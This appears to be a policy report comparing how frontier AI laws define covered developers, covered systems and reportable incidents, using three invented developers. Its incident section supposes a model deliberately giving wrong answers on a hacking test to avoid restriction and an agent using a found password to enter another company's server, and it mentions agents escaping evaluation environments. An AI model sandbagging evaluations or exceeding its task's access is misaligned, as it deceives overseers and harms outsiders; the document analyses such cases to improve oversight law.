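The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, uses both spending and revenue to sort developers into two tiers. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year. A very large one would also have to undergo assessment by a licensed outside body. Officials would apply the financial tests on the first day of every month, looking back 36 months. California's SB 53 uses the previous calendar year, so a company that launched a very successful product in February could remain outside the state's top tier until the following January.

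A company must meet both financial conditions in the FRONTIER Act to count as a large developer. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would therefore not qualify, however capable its internal model. SB 53's revenue condition leaves the same gap. A rule meant to cover dangerous models before release should apply to companies with high spending even if they have no revenue.

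The bill also shows how easily drafting errors can get into a technical test. The introduced text prints the compute figure with a multiplication sign, so its literal meaning is 260 operations rather than 10²⁶. It refers to the thresholds by letter, although the definitions are numbered. Its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which seems to leave out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court might well interpret the text as if these errors had been corrected, but a company could try to use the last one to avoid coverage.

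The EU test is more flexible. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model lacks the capabilities that justify those duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of weights, the training data, performance on capability tests and the number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

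Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and then to designate them. The bill itself sets no numerical cutoffs. Officials would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable, such as evading human oversight or speeding up cyberattacks. The bill would also cover a company that modifies someone else's model until the model crosses a threshold.

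A capability test measures danger directly, while compute only approximates it. But someone, usually the developer, must first measure the capability, and a developer that finds nothing is not covered. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by using compute or spending to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide what further duties apply.

### Should the test apply to the company or the model?

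*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues that a law should cover large AI developers as companies instead of waiting for a particular model to qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment before Ball joined the White House science office.

Critics of compute thresholds mainly object that training compute no longer tracks capability closely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. It performs better when it has more computing power to use while answering, but a count of training compute doesn't include that power. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

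Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use more compute to improve its behaviour and reasoning. That later stage once took about 1 percent of the total, but by 2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. A model whose first stage uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the Californian threshold if that stage is 99 percent of the total (about 9.1 × 10²⁵ operations), but above it if that stage is 80 percent (1.125 × 10²⁶).

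SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count this later training, but they don't clearly settle some other cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, or restarts a failed run from a saved copy, it isn't obvious whether the extra computation counts. Two states could therefore disagree about whether the same model is covered.

A developer can also keep a model's training compute just below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × weights × tokens, so a model with 500 billion weights and 34 trillion training tokens needs 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations. Cutting the data to 33 trillion tokens reduces this to 9.9 × 10²⁵. The two models would probably be almost identical, but only the first would make its developer subject to SB 53.

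Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a model test leaves out failures that aren't properties of a model. For example, a developer might fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a new training method. They compare AI developers to banks, where a lapse anywhere in the company can turn a sound product into a risky one overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

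Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect this spending threshold to need revising less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They also think it would exclude startups.

Spending is hard to count, especially at a company such as Google, where the same engineers and data centres serve search, advertising and AI. The definition of which research counts also depends on whether a company aims at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", which lawyers could dispute for years. A developer can at least estimate its compute from the design of a training run.

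An efficient company could also build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion, particularly by copying methods that richer companies paid to discover. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely to systems behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those systems. They still think the leading companies would need separate rules. They are probably right, but the spending test would then be only one part of a coverage rule, and the problem of cheap, capable models would remain unsolved.

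They also consider the risk that a company would split its spending between subsidiaries to avoid coverage. They argue that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be fairly obvious in an industry with perhaps five to ten leading US firms. This argument is convincing as long as the statute defines affiliates properly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a model to decide which companies qualify and then regulate those companies as a whole, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already do much of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan's best contribution is to separate the decision about which companies to cover from the decision about what to regulate. A law that identifies companies by their models can impose duties that extend beyond those models.

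### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies show where the tests disagree.

**Alder** trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has $20 billion in annual revenue. It has spent $25 billion on AI over the past three years, including $12 billion last year.

**Birch** trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and has $200 million in annual revenue. It has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years, including $600 million last year, and plans to spend about $700 million this year.

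Cedar trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a third of one country's banks use it. Cedar has $90 million in annual revenue and has spent $400 million on AI over three years.

Each company is assumed to operate wherever the law in question applies.

| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Covered by size | Covered by size | Covered by size |
| DORA | Depends on its financial customers | Depends on its financial customers | Often below the 10 percent screen |
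| Section 312L, UK | Depends on its financial customers | Depends on its financial customers | Likely, if essential services rely on the model |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, but not large | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Large | Not covered |
| EU compute presumption | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Depends on Commerce's thresholds | Depends on Commerce's thresholds | Depends on Commerce's thresholds |
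| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Alder is the easy case because every AI coverage test with fixed thresholds includes it. A draft rule that left out such a company would be useless. Financial regulators would still need evidence that banks depend on Alder, since its $20 billion in revenue could come entirely from consumers and programmers.

Birch is harder to judge. SB 53 requires it to report critical safety incidents but not to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework and a yearly audit, because Birch spent more than $1 billion over three years. If it had spent $900 million, the bill would not have treated it as a large developer, even with the same model.

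Whether that extra burden is needless depends on how capable Birch's model is, which neither figure measures. If Birch used old methods and its model is no better than ones anybody can download free, the audit would cost money and reveal little. But if the model can find and exploit software flaws better than Alder's, California's lighter treatment looks like a mistake. The EU approach is better here because Birch could try to rebut the presumption with evidence about what its model can do.

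Cedar is the company that the US AI laws do not cover. It has half the compute needed for SB 53, RAISE or the FRONTIER Act, so its revenue and spending don't matter. CIRCIA would cover it along with hundreds of thousands of other organisations, but only for reporting cyber incidents. If Cedar's service failed for a reason other than a cyber incident, no US law in the table would have required it to plan for the failure.

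The British test handles Cedar best, because HM Treasury could consider what the banks use the model for, which matters more than the fact that a third of them use it. An outage is a nuisance if staff use the model to draft emails, but it could stop payments or let fraud through if the banks use it to decide which payments to block as suspected fraud and nobody is available to take over.

Cedar could fall below DORA's percentage thresholds even if its customers were in the EU. A third of one country's banks would make up 10 percent of the EU's banks only if that country had at least 30 percent of them. Cedar's customers might also be small banks with few assets. DORA exempts a supplier outright if it works in only one member state and serves financial firms active only there. The EU authorities take this approach because they deal with risks to the whole Union, but a national regulator would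 want a lower threshold or the power to designate Cedar on its own.

The AI Act would cover Cedar through the compute presumption, since its model is five times above the threshold. Its banking customers would have almost no effect on that result, because a few hundred banks count as only a few hundred business users, far fewer than 10,000, even if millions of people bank with them. The extra duties would mostly concern the model's risks and security, so Cedar could comply with them and still have no fallback for its customers.

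A drafter could cover all three companies by using different criteria for different duties. Alder and Birch would be covered for safety testing and incident reports because of their compute or high spending, with lighter duties if tests found no dangerous capability. Cedar would be covered for continuity duties, whatever its size, because others depend on it. This is more complicated than a single threshold, but it avoids making Birch plan for outages that would harm nobody.

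### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold can end up covering some companies it shouldn't and missing others it should cover. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to cross the threshold, including many that are well behind the leaders. Better training methods also let a company reach the same capability with less compute and stay below the threshold.

The second effect is easy to estimate. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* years, then after *t* years a developer needs

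compute now = original compute × (1/2)^(t/h)

Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every year. A capability that first required 10²⁶ operations would then require 5 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three. Cedar's model would match last year's models at California's threshold, but Cedar would have no duties under that state's law.

Thresholds based on money also become outdated. Inflation gradually lowers them in real terms, and a growing market pushes more companies past a fixed revenue threshold without making their models more dangerous. But when development gets cheaper, a company can fall below a spending threshold while doing the same work.

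The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review its thresholds at least every two years. The department would have to aim for thresholds that cover dangerous developers and leave out the rest, taking account of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation. But it could only raise the thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which would require Congress to act.

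Letting the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it protects small companies from a regulator that keeps extending its rules to more developers. Congress could allow reductions in the threshold and still keep some of that protection, for example by requiring published evidence that models below the threshold had dangerous capabilities. The bill already delays any change for at least 180 days after publication, which would give newly covered companies time to prepare.

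Officials also need a way to act between reviews. The EU can do so by designating a model below 10²⁵ operations, and the Commerce Department could use its broader power under the AI Incident Reporting Act. A US statute could combine fixed thresholds with a narrow designation power that requires written reasons and includes a right of appeal. Most companies could still tell whether they are covered, and the department could cover a company like Cedar without lowering the threshold for other developers.

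## Deciding which systems inside a developer are covered

The law has to specify which of a developer's systems are covered. Alder, the invented developer with $20 billion in revenue, meets every company-level test that has a fixed threshold, but it runs a payroll system and a recruitment website as well as the servers that hold its model weights. Requiring a simulated attack on all of them every year would waste most of the money spent. If Alder could choose the systems itself, it would be tempted to pick the ones it already defends well.

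Regulators of the North American grid, Hong Kong's essential services and Britain's financial suppliers decide which systems are covered in different ways, but all of them start from a service that people depend on. Applied to AI developers, that approach could miss a developer's most dangerous model if the model has no customers.

### The grid standard: effects within 15 minutes

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's security standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the US. NERC's *CIP-002-8* sets rules for how utilities sort their computer systems by the harm that "loss, compromise, or misuse" could do to the grid.

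The sorting depends on whether equipment would harm grid facilities within 15 minutes if it were unavailable, degraded or misused (Federal Register, 2013). The 15 minutes start when the equipment fails to act or acts wrongly, so a circuit-breaker controller still meets the definition even if an intruder hides in it for months first. The time limit excludes a billing system, because late bills don't interrupt the power supply.

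A utility then goes through its control centres, substations, power stations and restoration equipment and gives the systems one of three ratings:

- **High** covers systems at the most important control centres, such as one that balances at least 3,000 megawatts of generation.
- **Medium** includes systems shared by the generating units of a plant of 1,500 megawatts or more, if their failure could affect that much capacity within 15 minutes.
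- **Low** covers the remaining systems within the standard. The utility lists only the sites that contain them.

Some criteria use points. A substation linked to at least three others gets 700 points for each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts and 1,300 for each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts. Its systems rate medium if the total exceeds 3,000. A substation with four 230-kilovolt lines scores 2,800, which is too low, but a fifth line would raise its score to 3,500.

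Engineers can check such numbers against models of the grid. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) describes a field test in which NERC studied 22 organisations under a range of power flows before it set a 6,000-point threshold for certain control centres. Nobody has an equally well-tested model of how harm would spread from an AI developer, so a points system for AI would look more precise than it was.

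FERC approved CIP-002-8 on 19 March 2026, but the 2016 version, CIP-002-5.1a, applies until the new one takes effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the effective date for the wider package of standards. FERC's formula is the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after its order took effect on 26 May 2026, which seems to give 1 July 2028. FERC also approved a revised definition of the covered equipment, so anyone borrowing the 15-minute test should use the new wording.

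### Hong Kong: the role in a core function

Walsh (2026), a lawyer in Hong Kong, describes the city's ordinance as its first substantial cybersecurity law to apply across sectors.

Under the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance* (2025), regulators first identify a critical infrastructure, then designate its operator, and finally designate critical computer systems. Whether a system is designated depends on its role in the infrastructure's "core function". For infrastructure that provides an essential service, the core function is providing that service. For other infrastructure, it is any function essential to critical social or economic activities in Hong Kong. A railway's signalling system would presumably qualify, but not its recruitment website.

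The regulator designates the systems, so an operator can't leave one off the list. Because regulators can designate only the systems they know about, the ordinance lets them demand information for this purpose and requires operators to report material changes to certain systems.

Once regulators designate a system, the ordinance protects the confidentiality of its data as well as its availability. Under that approach, theft of weights would matter only if the system storing them was important enough to the core function to be designated.

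### The UK: services that matter to the financial system

British regulators start from a service and work back to whatever supports it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Critical Third Parties Instrument 2024* applies most of its duties to a "systemic third party service", meaning one that poses the same threat to the financial system that HM Treasury looks for when it designates a supplier.

"Disruption" includes a service "not performing as intended", so it would cover a model that stayed online but began approving fraudulent payments. Within 12 months of designation, the supplier must also map the people, technology and other resources it uses to deliver, support and maintain each systemic service, so the rules can cover internal systems, such as a database, that no bank knows about.

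The regulators originally proposed a wider scope. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties*, the final version limits five of the six general conduct rules to systemic services, and the regulators will keep that choice under review. The sixth rule, on being open with regulators, applies to all services a supplier provides to financial firms.

The regulators could widen the scope again, but the FCA can make these rules only for services for financial firms, so it would need new legislation to regulate an AI laboratory's private research.

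### An inventory of Alder's systems

Suppose that British banks use Alder's model to decide which payments to block, and HM Treasury has designated Alder as a critical third party. Applying the grid test to Alder then means replacing the reliable operation of the grid with the reliable operation of Alder's public service, and applying the Hong Kong test means treating the provision of that service as the core function.

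Weight storage holds the master copies of Alder's models. If an attacker deleted them, the public service would keep running for a while, because the machines that answer customers have their own copies in memory, but Alder would struggle to restart those machines or add new ones. Theft or tampering could be worse, because a thief could run the model without Alder's monitoring, and an intruder who altered the master file could change the model for every customer. Americans for Responsible Innovation note that a damaged model is hard to spot from its behaviour, because a model's answers vary anyway.

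Training clusters are the linked chips Alder uses to train its next model. An outage delays that model but doesn't affect current customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation say that losing even 0.1 percent of the data packets sent across a cluster can stall a training run. Someone who controlled the cluster could add poisoned training data or use the chips to train their own model.

The public inference service runs finished models and sends answers to customers. If it goes down, every product built on it may stop working. An intruder could read customers' prompts, and a customer could use the model to write attack code.

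Staff and AI agents use Alder's internal research platform to write code, run experiments and work with unreleased models. An outage would delay some research, but an agent or intruder with the platform's permissions might copy model weights, alter training code or switch off monitoring.

Evaluation environments are where staff test what a model can do. An outage might delay a release, but misuse is much more serious because testers may remove a model's safeguards and give it hacking tools to measure its full abilities. If the environment fails to contain the model, the model can attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

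Safeguards and monitoring include filters that block dangerous requests and software that tracks what agents do. If a filter fails, Alder's service might shut down or keep running without it, depending on the design. An intruder who disables the monitoring can hide everything else they do.

| System | Grid test | Hong Kong test | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Yes, if altered weights could disrupt the service within 15 minutes; theft alone doesn't count | Likely for released models | Yes, for the banks' model |
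| Training clusters | No | Unlikely | Only if Alder uses them to update the banks' model |
| Public inference service | Yes | Yes | Only the part that serves the banks |
| Internal research platform | Only if it can quickly disrupt the public service | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Evaluation environments | No | Unlikely | Only if Alder uses them to test updates to the banks' model |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Yes, if their failure stops the service | Likely, if the service can't run without them | Yes, where they support the banks' service |

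The last row shows a bad incentive, since a riskier design could bring fewer duties. If Alder's service shuts down whenever a filter fails, the filter is essential to the service, and the grid and Hong Kong tests would probably cover it. If the service carries on unfiltered, Alder can argue that the filter isn't essential. The British definition of disruption partly solves this, because an unfiltered model isn't performing as intended, but it applies only to services for the finance sector.

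### Why these tests miss internal models

Suppose Alder, an AI developer, finishes a model that is much better at hacking than anything it sells, and only 200 researchers can use it. Switching the model off would not disrupt any bank or hospital, so a test based on loss of service would give it low priority, even though Alder may still be learning what it can do.

The grid test usefully includes misuse, but measures it by the damage to the grid. That makes sense for a utility, because someone who takes over its circuit breakers will usually harm the grid. But when an agent escapes from an evaluation environment, the victim may be another company, and Alder's own service can keep running normally.

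Hong Kong's ordinance ties the core function to essential services or critical social and economic activities, and private research on an unreleased model hardly fits either. This would make it hard for a regulator following Hong Kong's approach to treat evaluation environments as essential by defining the core function as "developing AI safely".

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks that internal use of their models could create. Apart from the security of unreleased weights, the law mostly leaves developers to decide which computer systems need protection.

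### Wording that would include them

A drafter could keep a test for loss of service and add one for harm to outsiders. For example:

> A **covered system** is a computer system, model or service that a covered developer or its affiliate owns, rents or controls, if its loss or malfunction could interrupt an essential service that has no workable substitute, or if its theft, misuse or escape from control could seriously harm people or organisations outside the developer. A system can be covered even if nobody outside the developer uses it. Unless the regulator agrees otherwise, covered systems include any system that (1) stores or can copy the weights of a covered model; (2) lets a covered model run code, use tools or send data over a network, including during training, evaluation and internal research; (3) restricts, monitors or can shut down a model described in item 2; or (4) has administrative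 control over a system described in items 1 to 3.

"Covered model" would need its own definition, based on compute or tested capability. The definition should include partly trained models, because developers save copies during training and can run them as agents before training ends.

Paragraph (a) could use a time limit like the one in the grid rules, adjusted to how long hospitals or banks can manage without the service. Paragraph (b) shouldn't have a time limit, because a thief might keep stolen weights for months before using them, and the delay wouldn't make the theft less serious.

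The numbered list prevents a developer from excluding an evaluation environment merely because it thinks an escape is unlikely. The developer would have to persuade the regulator first.

Item 2 could include thousands of laptops on which engineers let a coding agent run commands, and full security testing for each one would be excessive. The high, medium and low ratings used for the grid could solve this problem. The high rating could cover the weights of the most capable models, evaluations with safeguards removed, and the controls that shut models down. Agents that can change training code or the public service could rate medium. Ordinary laptops could rate low, and the developer would describe them as a group, much as utilities list sites with low-rated systems.

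### Shared cloud infrastructure

One physical machine can run several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved changes to the grid rules to allow for this, including new definitions of shared infrastructure and management interfaces. Management interfaces matter because someone who controls the layer beneath the virtual machines may be able to reach all of them.

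The same problem arises when a developer's chips serve customers in the morning and run a dangerous hacking test at night. A law could give shared hardware the rating of the most sensitive job it runs. One test might then put a whole cluster in the top category. The developer could avoid this by running such tests on separate machines, which would also be safer.

Ownership is harder to deal with because a developer that rents its chips can't inspect the building or vet the cloud provider's staff. The UK rules require a designated supplier to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that its essential subcontractors know about its duties, help it comply and give regulators relevant information. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) describes a "shared responsibility model", in which a contract divides responsibility for a service's security between supplier and customer.

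Contracts may not be enough for AI, because a small developer has little power to make Amazon or Microsoft accept an inspection. The regulator should therefore be able to demand information directly from the cloud provider, though the developer should still have to list every provider it relies on. *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), gives a useful starting list that includes data sources, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels.

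The law should also cover affiliates, because the company that sells Alder's service to British banks might own no chips and employ no researchers.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Copies of the model can then run on thousands of other people's machines. The developer can't monitor, correct or shut down those copies, so it couldn't meet a duty to do so.

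The proposed wording covers only systems the developer "owns, rents or controls", so it would exclude copies of an open-weight model that others run. It would still cover the training cluster, the evaluations before release and any version the developer hosts itself. Those evaluations matter more for an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw the weights if it finds a problem later.

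The download site needs protection too, since an attacker who replaced the published file could attack everyone who installed the replacement. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing a digital signature that lets users check their copies.

If a bank downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, the bank should become responsible for keeping it available, because the developer no longer supplies a service that can go down. However, a flaw in the model's weights could still affect every bank that uses them.

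### Systems that change between reviews

Utilities must review their list of systems at least every 15 months and have a senior manager approve it. That is often enough for substations, which change slowly, but an AI developer could train a new model, give it access to the internet and replace it before the next review.

Some existing rules govern individual changes. The FCA requires a critical third party to assess, test and approve any change to a systemic service before making it. FERC's new standards give utilities more ways to manage changes, because comparing a system with a fixed record of its approved settings works poorly when virtual machines move between servers.

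An AI law should keep a yearly review and also require developers to rate a system again before they take specific steps. These could include using a new model as an agent for the first time, adding a connection between an evaluation environment and the internet, removing a model's safeguards and transferring weights to another site.

The developer should first decide which of its systems are covered, since a test environment may exist for only a few hours and no regulator could designate each one in time. The regulator could then correct mistakes and add whole types of system, such as every environment used for hacking tests.

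Penalties for failing to identify a covered system would need to reflect how important that system is. Under CIP-002-8, a utility with 100 or fewer high- and medium-impact systems commits only a lower-level violation if it misses up to five of them. That would be a poor rule for a developer, because the one system it missed might store the weights of its best model.

Drafters also need to decide what happens when a system can't meet a requirement. NERC proposed letting utilities use an equally effective alternative if they could show that a system couldn't do what a rule required. FERC accepted the idea but worried that utilities would grant themselves exceptions without the regulator seeing them. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, make utilities report each use and send FERC combined figures every year. An AI developer that couldn't record every action its agents took could have a similar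 exception, provided the regulator knew about it and checked the alternative.

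## Defining an incident that must be reported

After deciding which of a developer's systems to cover, drafters have to decide which events the developer must report. The definition needs to be wide enough that the authority hears about serious events, but narrow enough that officials can find those reports among the trivial ones. The definitions in the US state laws on frontier AI are quite narrow. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of even the most capable model's weights unless somebody is hurt as a result.

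### Four choices and four invented events

A definition can require actual harm or include events that might cause it. Reports of actual harm are fewer and easier to check, but they come too late to prevent that harm. Reporting potential harm gives an earlier warning, but engineers may have to guess under pressure what might have happened.

Reporting thresholds can be numerical or descriptive. A numerical threshold such as "more than 30 minutes" is easier to apply than a descriptive one such as "serious", which lawyers can interpret differently. But numerical thresholds work poorly for events that nobody foresaw, and AI produces many of them.

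The definition of a reportable incident can cover harm to the AI system, harm caused by it, or both. It can also include or exclude near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A theft of model weights is not a near miss, because the thief may still use them.

Suppose that four things happen to Alder, the largest of the invented developers:

- In the theft, an intruder copies the weights of a model that Alder sells to the public. Investigators find no sign that anyone has used the copy.
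- In the outage, a faulty update takes the same model offline for six hours. Hospitals use it to sort referrals by urgency, and their staff go back to sorting by hand. No patient comes to serious harm.
- In the deception, testers measure the hacking skill of an unreleased model. Its written reasoning shows that it gave wrong answers on purpose so that Alder wouldn't restrict it.
- In the break-in, an engineer asks an agent to fix a billing program. The agent finds a password in an old file, logs in to another company's server and reads some records, but damages nothing.

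### CIRCIA: four impacts and no numbers

CISA's 2024 proposal for CIRCIA starts from a "cyber incident", an occurrence that actually jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority. The word "actually" leaves out attacks that failed. A covered organisation would have to report an incident that leads to any one of four impacts:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems
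- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services
- unauthorised access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or the supply chain

The proposal explains "substantial" and "serious" with examples instead of numerical thresholds. A short outage of a noncritical public website probably wouldn't count, but a long loss of service to customers probably would. The wording on supplier compromises has no qualifier like "substantial", so as written, even minor unauthorized access through a supplier must be reported.

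Alder would have to report the theft as a loss of confidentiality. It probably wouldn't have to report the outage, because it had lawful authority to install its own update. The larger gap is that Alder wouldn't have to report the break-in, although its agent did the damage, because all four impacts concern the reporting organisation's own systems. The other company might have a duty, if CIRCIA covers it and the impact is large enough, but it may not know that anyone logged in.

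### NIS2 and DORA: thresholds with numbers

The EU's NIS2 Directive calls an incident significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds detail for cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces and other digital providers. One of these is enough:

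- a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower
- the loss of trade secrets to an outsider
- a death or considerable damage to someone's health
- successful unauthorised access, apparently malicious, that could severely disrupt operations

An incident must be reported if it caused, or could cause, the loss, leak or injury. Cloud providers must also report when a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or when access is limited for more than an hour for over 5 percent of its EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

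A company that sells access to models over the internet has a fair chance of counting as a cloud provider. If Alder does, it must report the outage, whatever the cause, and it must also report the theft because the weights are presumably trade secrets. It would not have to report the deception or the break-in.

A fixed threshold of €500,000 doesn't scale with a company's size. Alder, with $20 billion in annual revenue, takes in that much roughly every 15 minutes, so almost any incident that interrupts its income could exceed the threshold. For a small hosting firm, the 5 percent rule would set a much lower threshold.

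DORA requires banks and other financial firms to report major incidents. Under the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may lead to data losses or meets at least two of the thresholds below.

| Criterion | Main threshold under DORA |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10 percent of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, or over 10 percent of normal daily transactions |
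| Reputation | Signs such as media coverage or repeated complaints |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime for a service that supports critical or important functions |
| Geography | Effects in at least two member states |
| Data | Losses that harm the firm's business objectives or its compliance with regulation |
| Cost | Over €100,000 |

If a bank used Alder's model to screen payments, the six-hour outage would pass the duration threshold, but it would have to meet a second threshold, such as the number of clients affected, before the bank had to report it. Requiring two thresholds excludes long outages of services that few people use. The rule would be awkward for Alder itself, which can time an outage but can't count the patients or bank customers affected.

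NIS2 and DORA both count small incidents together if they happen at least twice in six months and seem to have the same root cause. AI law should copy this, because a flaw in a model tends to cause the same failure many times.

Other infrastructure regimes differ mainly in how much harm must already have occurred before an incident has to be reported. Hong Kong's ordinance covers only incidents that have had an actual adverse effect on the security of a critical computer system. Britain's rules for critical third parties cover serious disruption to a systemic service and events that may seriously harm customers' data or other assets. The UK bill would extend the 2018 rules to incidents that are likely to have a significant impact. Australia sets the shortest deadline for incidents that materially disrupt an essential service and gives operators longer to report those with a smaller impact.

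### SB 53, RAISE and Illinois SB 315

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying out of the company), that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
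4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

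The wording of the second item is ambiguous. If a model helps someone release a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds but kills ten, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, since fewer than 50 people died. A regulator could answer that the risk was catastrophic and the ten deaths were harm from it. A drafter who copies the wording should specify which reading applies.

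Only the fourth item covers an event before anyone is harmed. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which sensibly exempts routine safety research. Alder's test measured hacking, so the exclusion doesn't apply. But Alder could argue that a test is not a "control" and that one dishonest result does not materially increase catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has a strong incentive to be lenient.

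Alder would not have to report the other three events. Nobody was injured in the theft or the break-in, and an outage isn't a loss of control in any ordinary sense.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four kinds of incident as California, almost word for word. In California, the duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, it also begins when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by leaving an investigation open. New York also does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. Otherwise, a drop in share prices could turn a minor event into a billion-dollar catastrophe.

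All three include a question for the developer about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so an incident involving an unreleased model counts if it meets the definition. The weakness is the injury condition, because stolen weights can change hands several times before anyone uses them, and by then the developer may be unable to show that the theft led to the injury. The condition makes sense for a car recall, where the defect and the injury are closely linked.

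### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act keeps the same four headings but removes the injury condition from two of them. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, any modification or exfiltration of them, and any loss of control. Deception already required no injury under the state laws, so three of the bill's four triggers would require none. The deception trigger would still require a materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill also counts help with cyber weapons, which California's list omits, as a possible source of such a risk.

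Alder would have to report the theft. It might also have to report the break-in, depending on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. An agent that logs in to a stranger's server has clearly gone beyond its task, but the engineer could still have closed the program at any moment, so lawyers could disagree about whether this was a loss of control or a bug. The weights trigger, by contrast, would cover even trivial incidents, since an employee who opens the wrong folder and closes it again has technically had unauthorised access.

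The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Incident Reporting Act covers much more:

| Item | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| A | A model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access |
| B | Access to or theft of weights, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to copy them out |
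| C | Capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure |
| D | Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research |
| E | Capabilities that could materially help someone get or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons |
| F | Near misses of the kinds above |
| G | Anything else that the Commerce Department adds by rule |

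Items C to E apply only if the consequences could be serious for national security or public safety. Item A has no such condition, so it covers the deception and the break-in regardless of how dangerous they were.

The federal bill's exception for testing is also better than California's. SB 53 exempts everything a model does in a test designed to elicit deception, while the federal bill exempts it only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that it would act the same way in deployment. Under the federal bill, a developer that found its model lying in an honesty test would have to report it if there was good reason to expect the same behaviour from the copies customers use.

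The near-miss clause applies only if the incident was reasonably likely, posed a serious risk, and was prevented only by luck or someone else's conduct. If Alder's own safeguards stopped the theft, the clause would not apply, although item B would still cover a credible attempt.

Item D appears to contain a drafting mistake. Engineers normally ask a model to do research, so a model that automated half of Alder's laboratory might fall outside the item because somebody had prompted it.

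Neither bill covers the outage, unless the Commerce Department used item G.

### "Serious incident" in the EU

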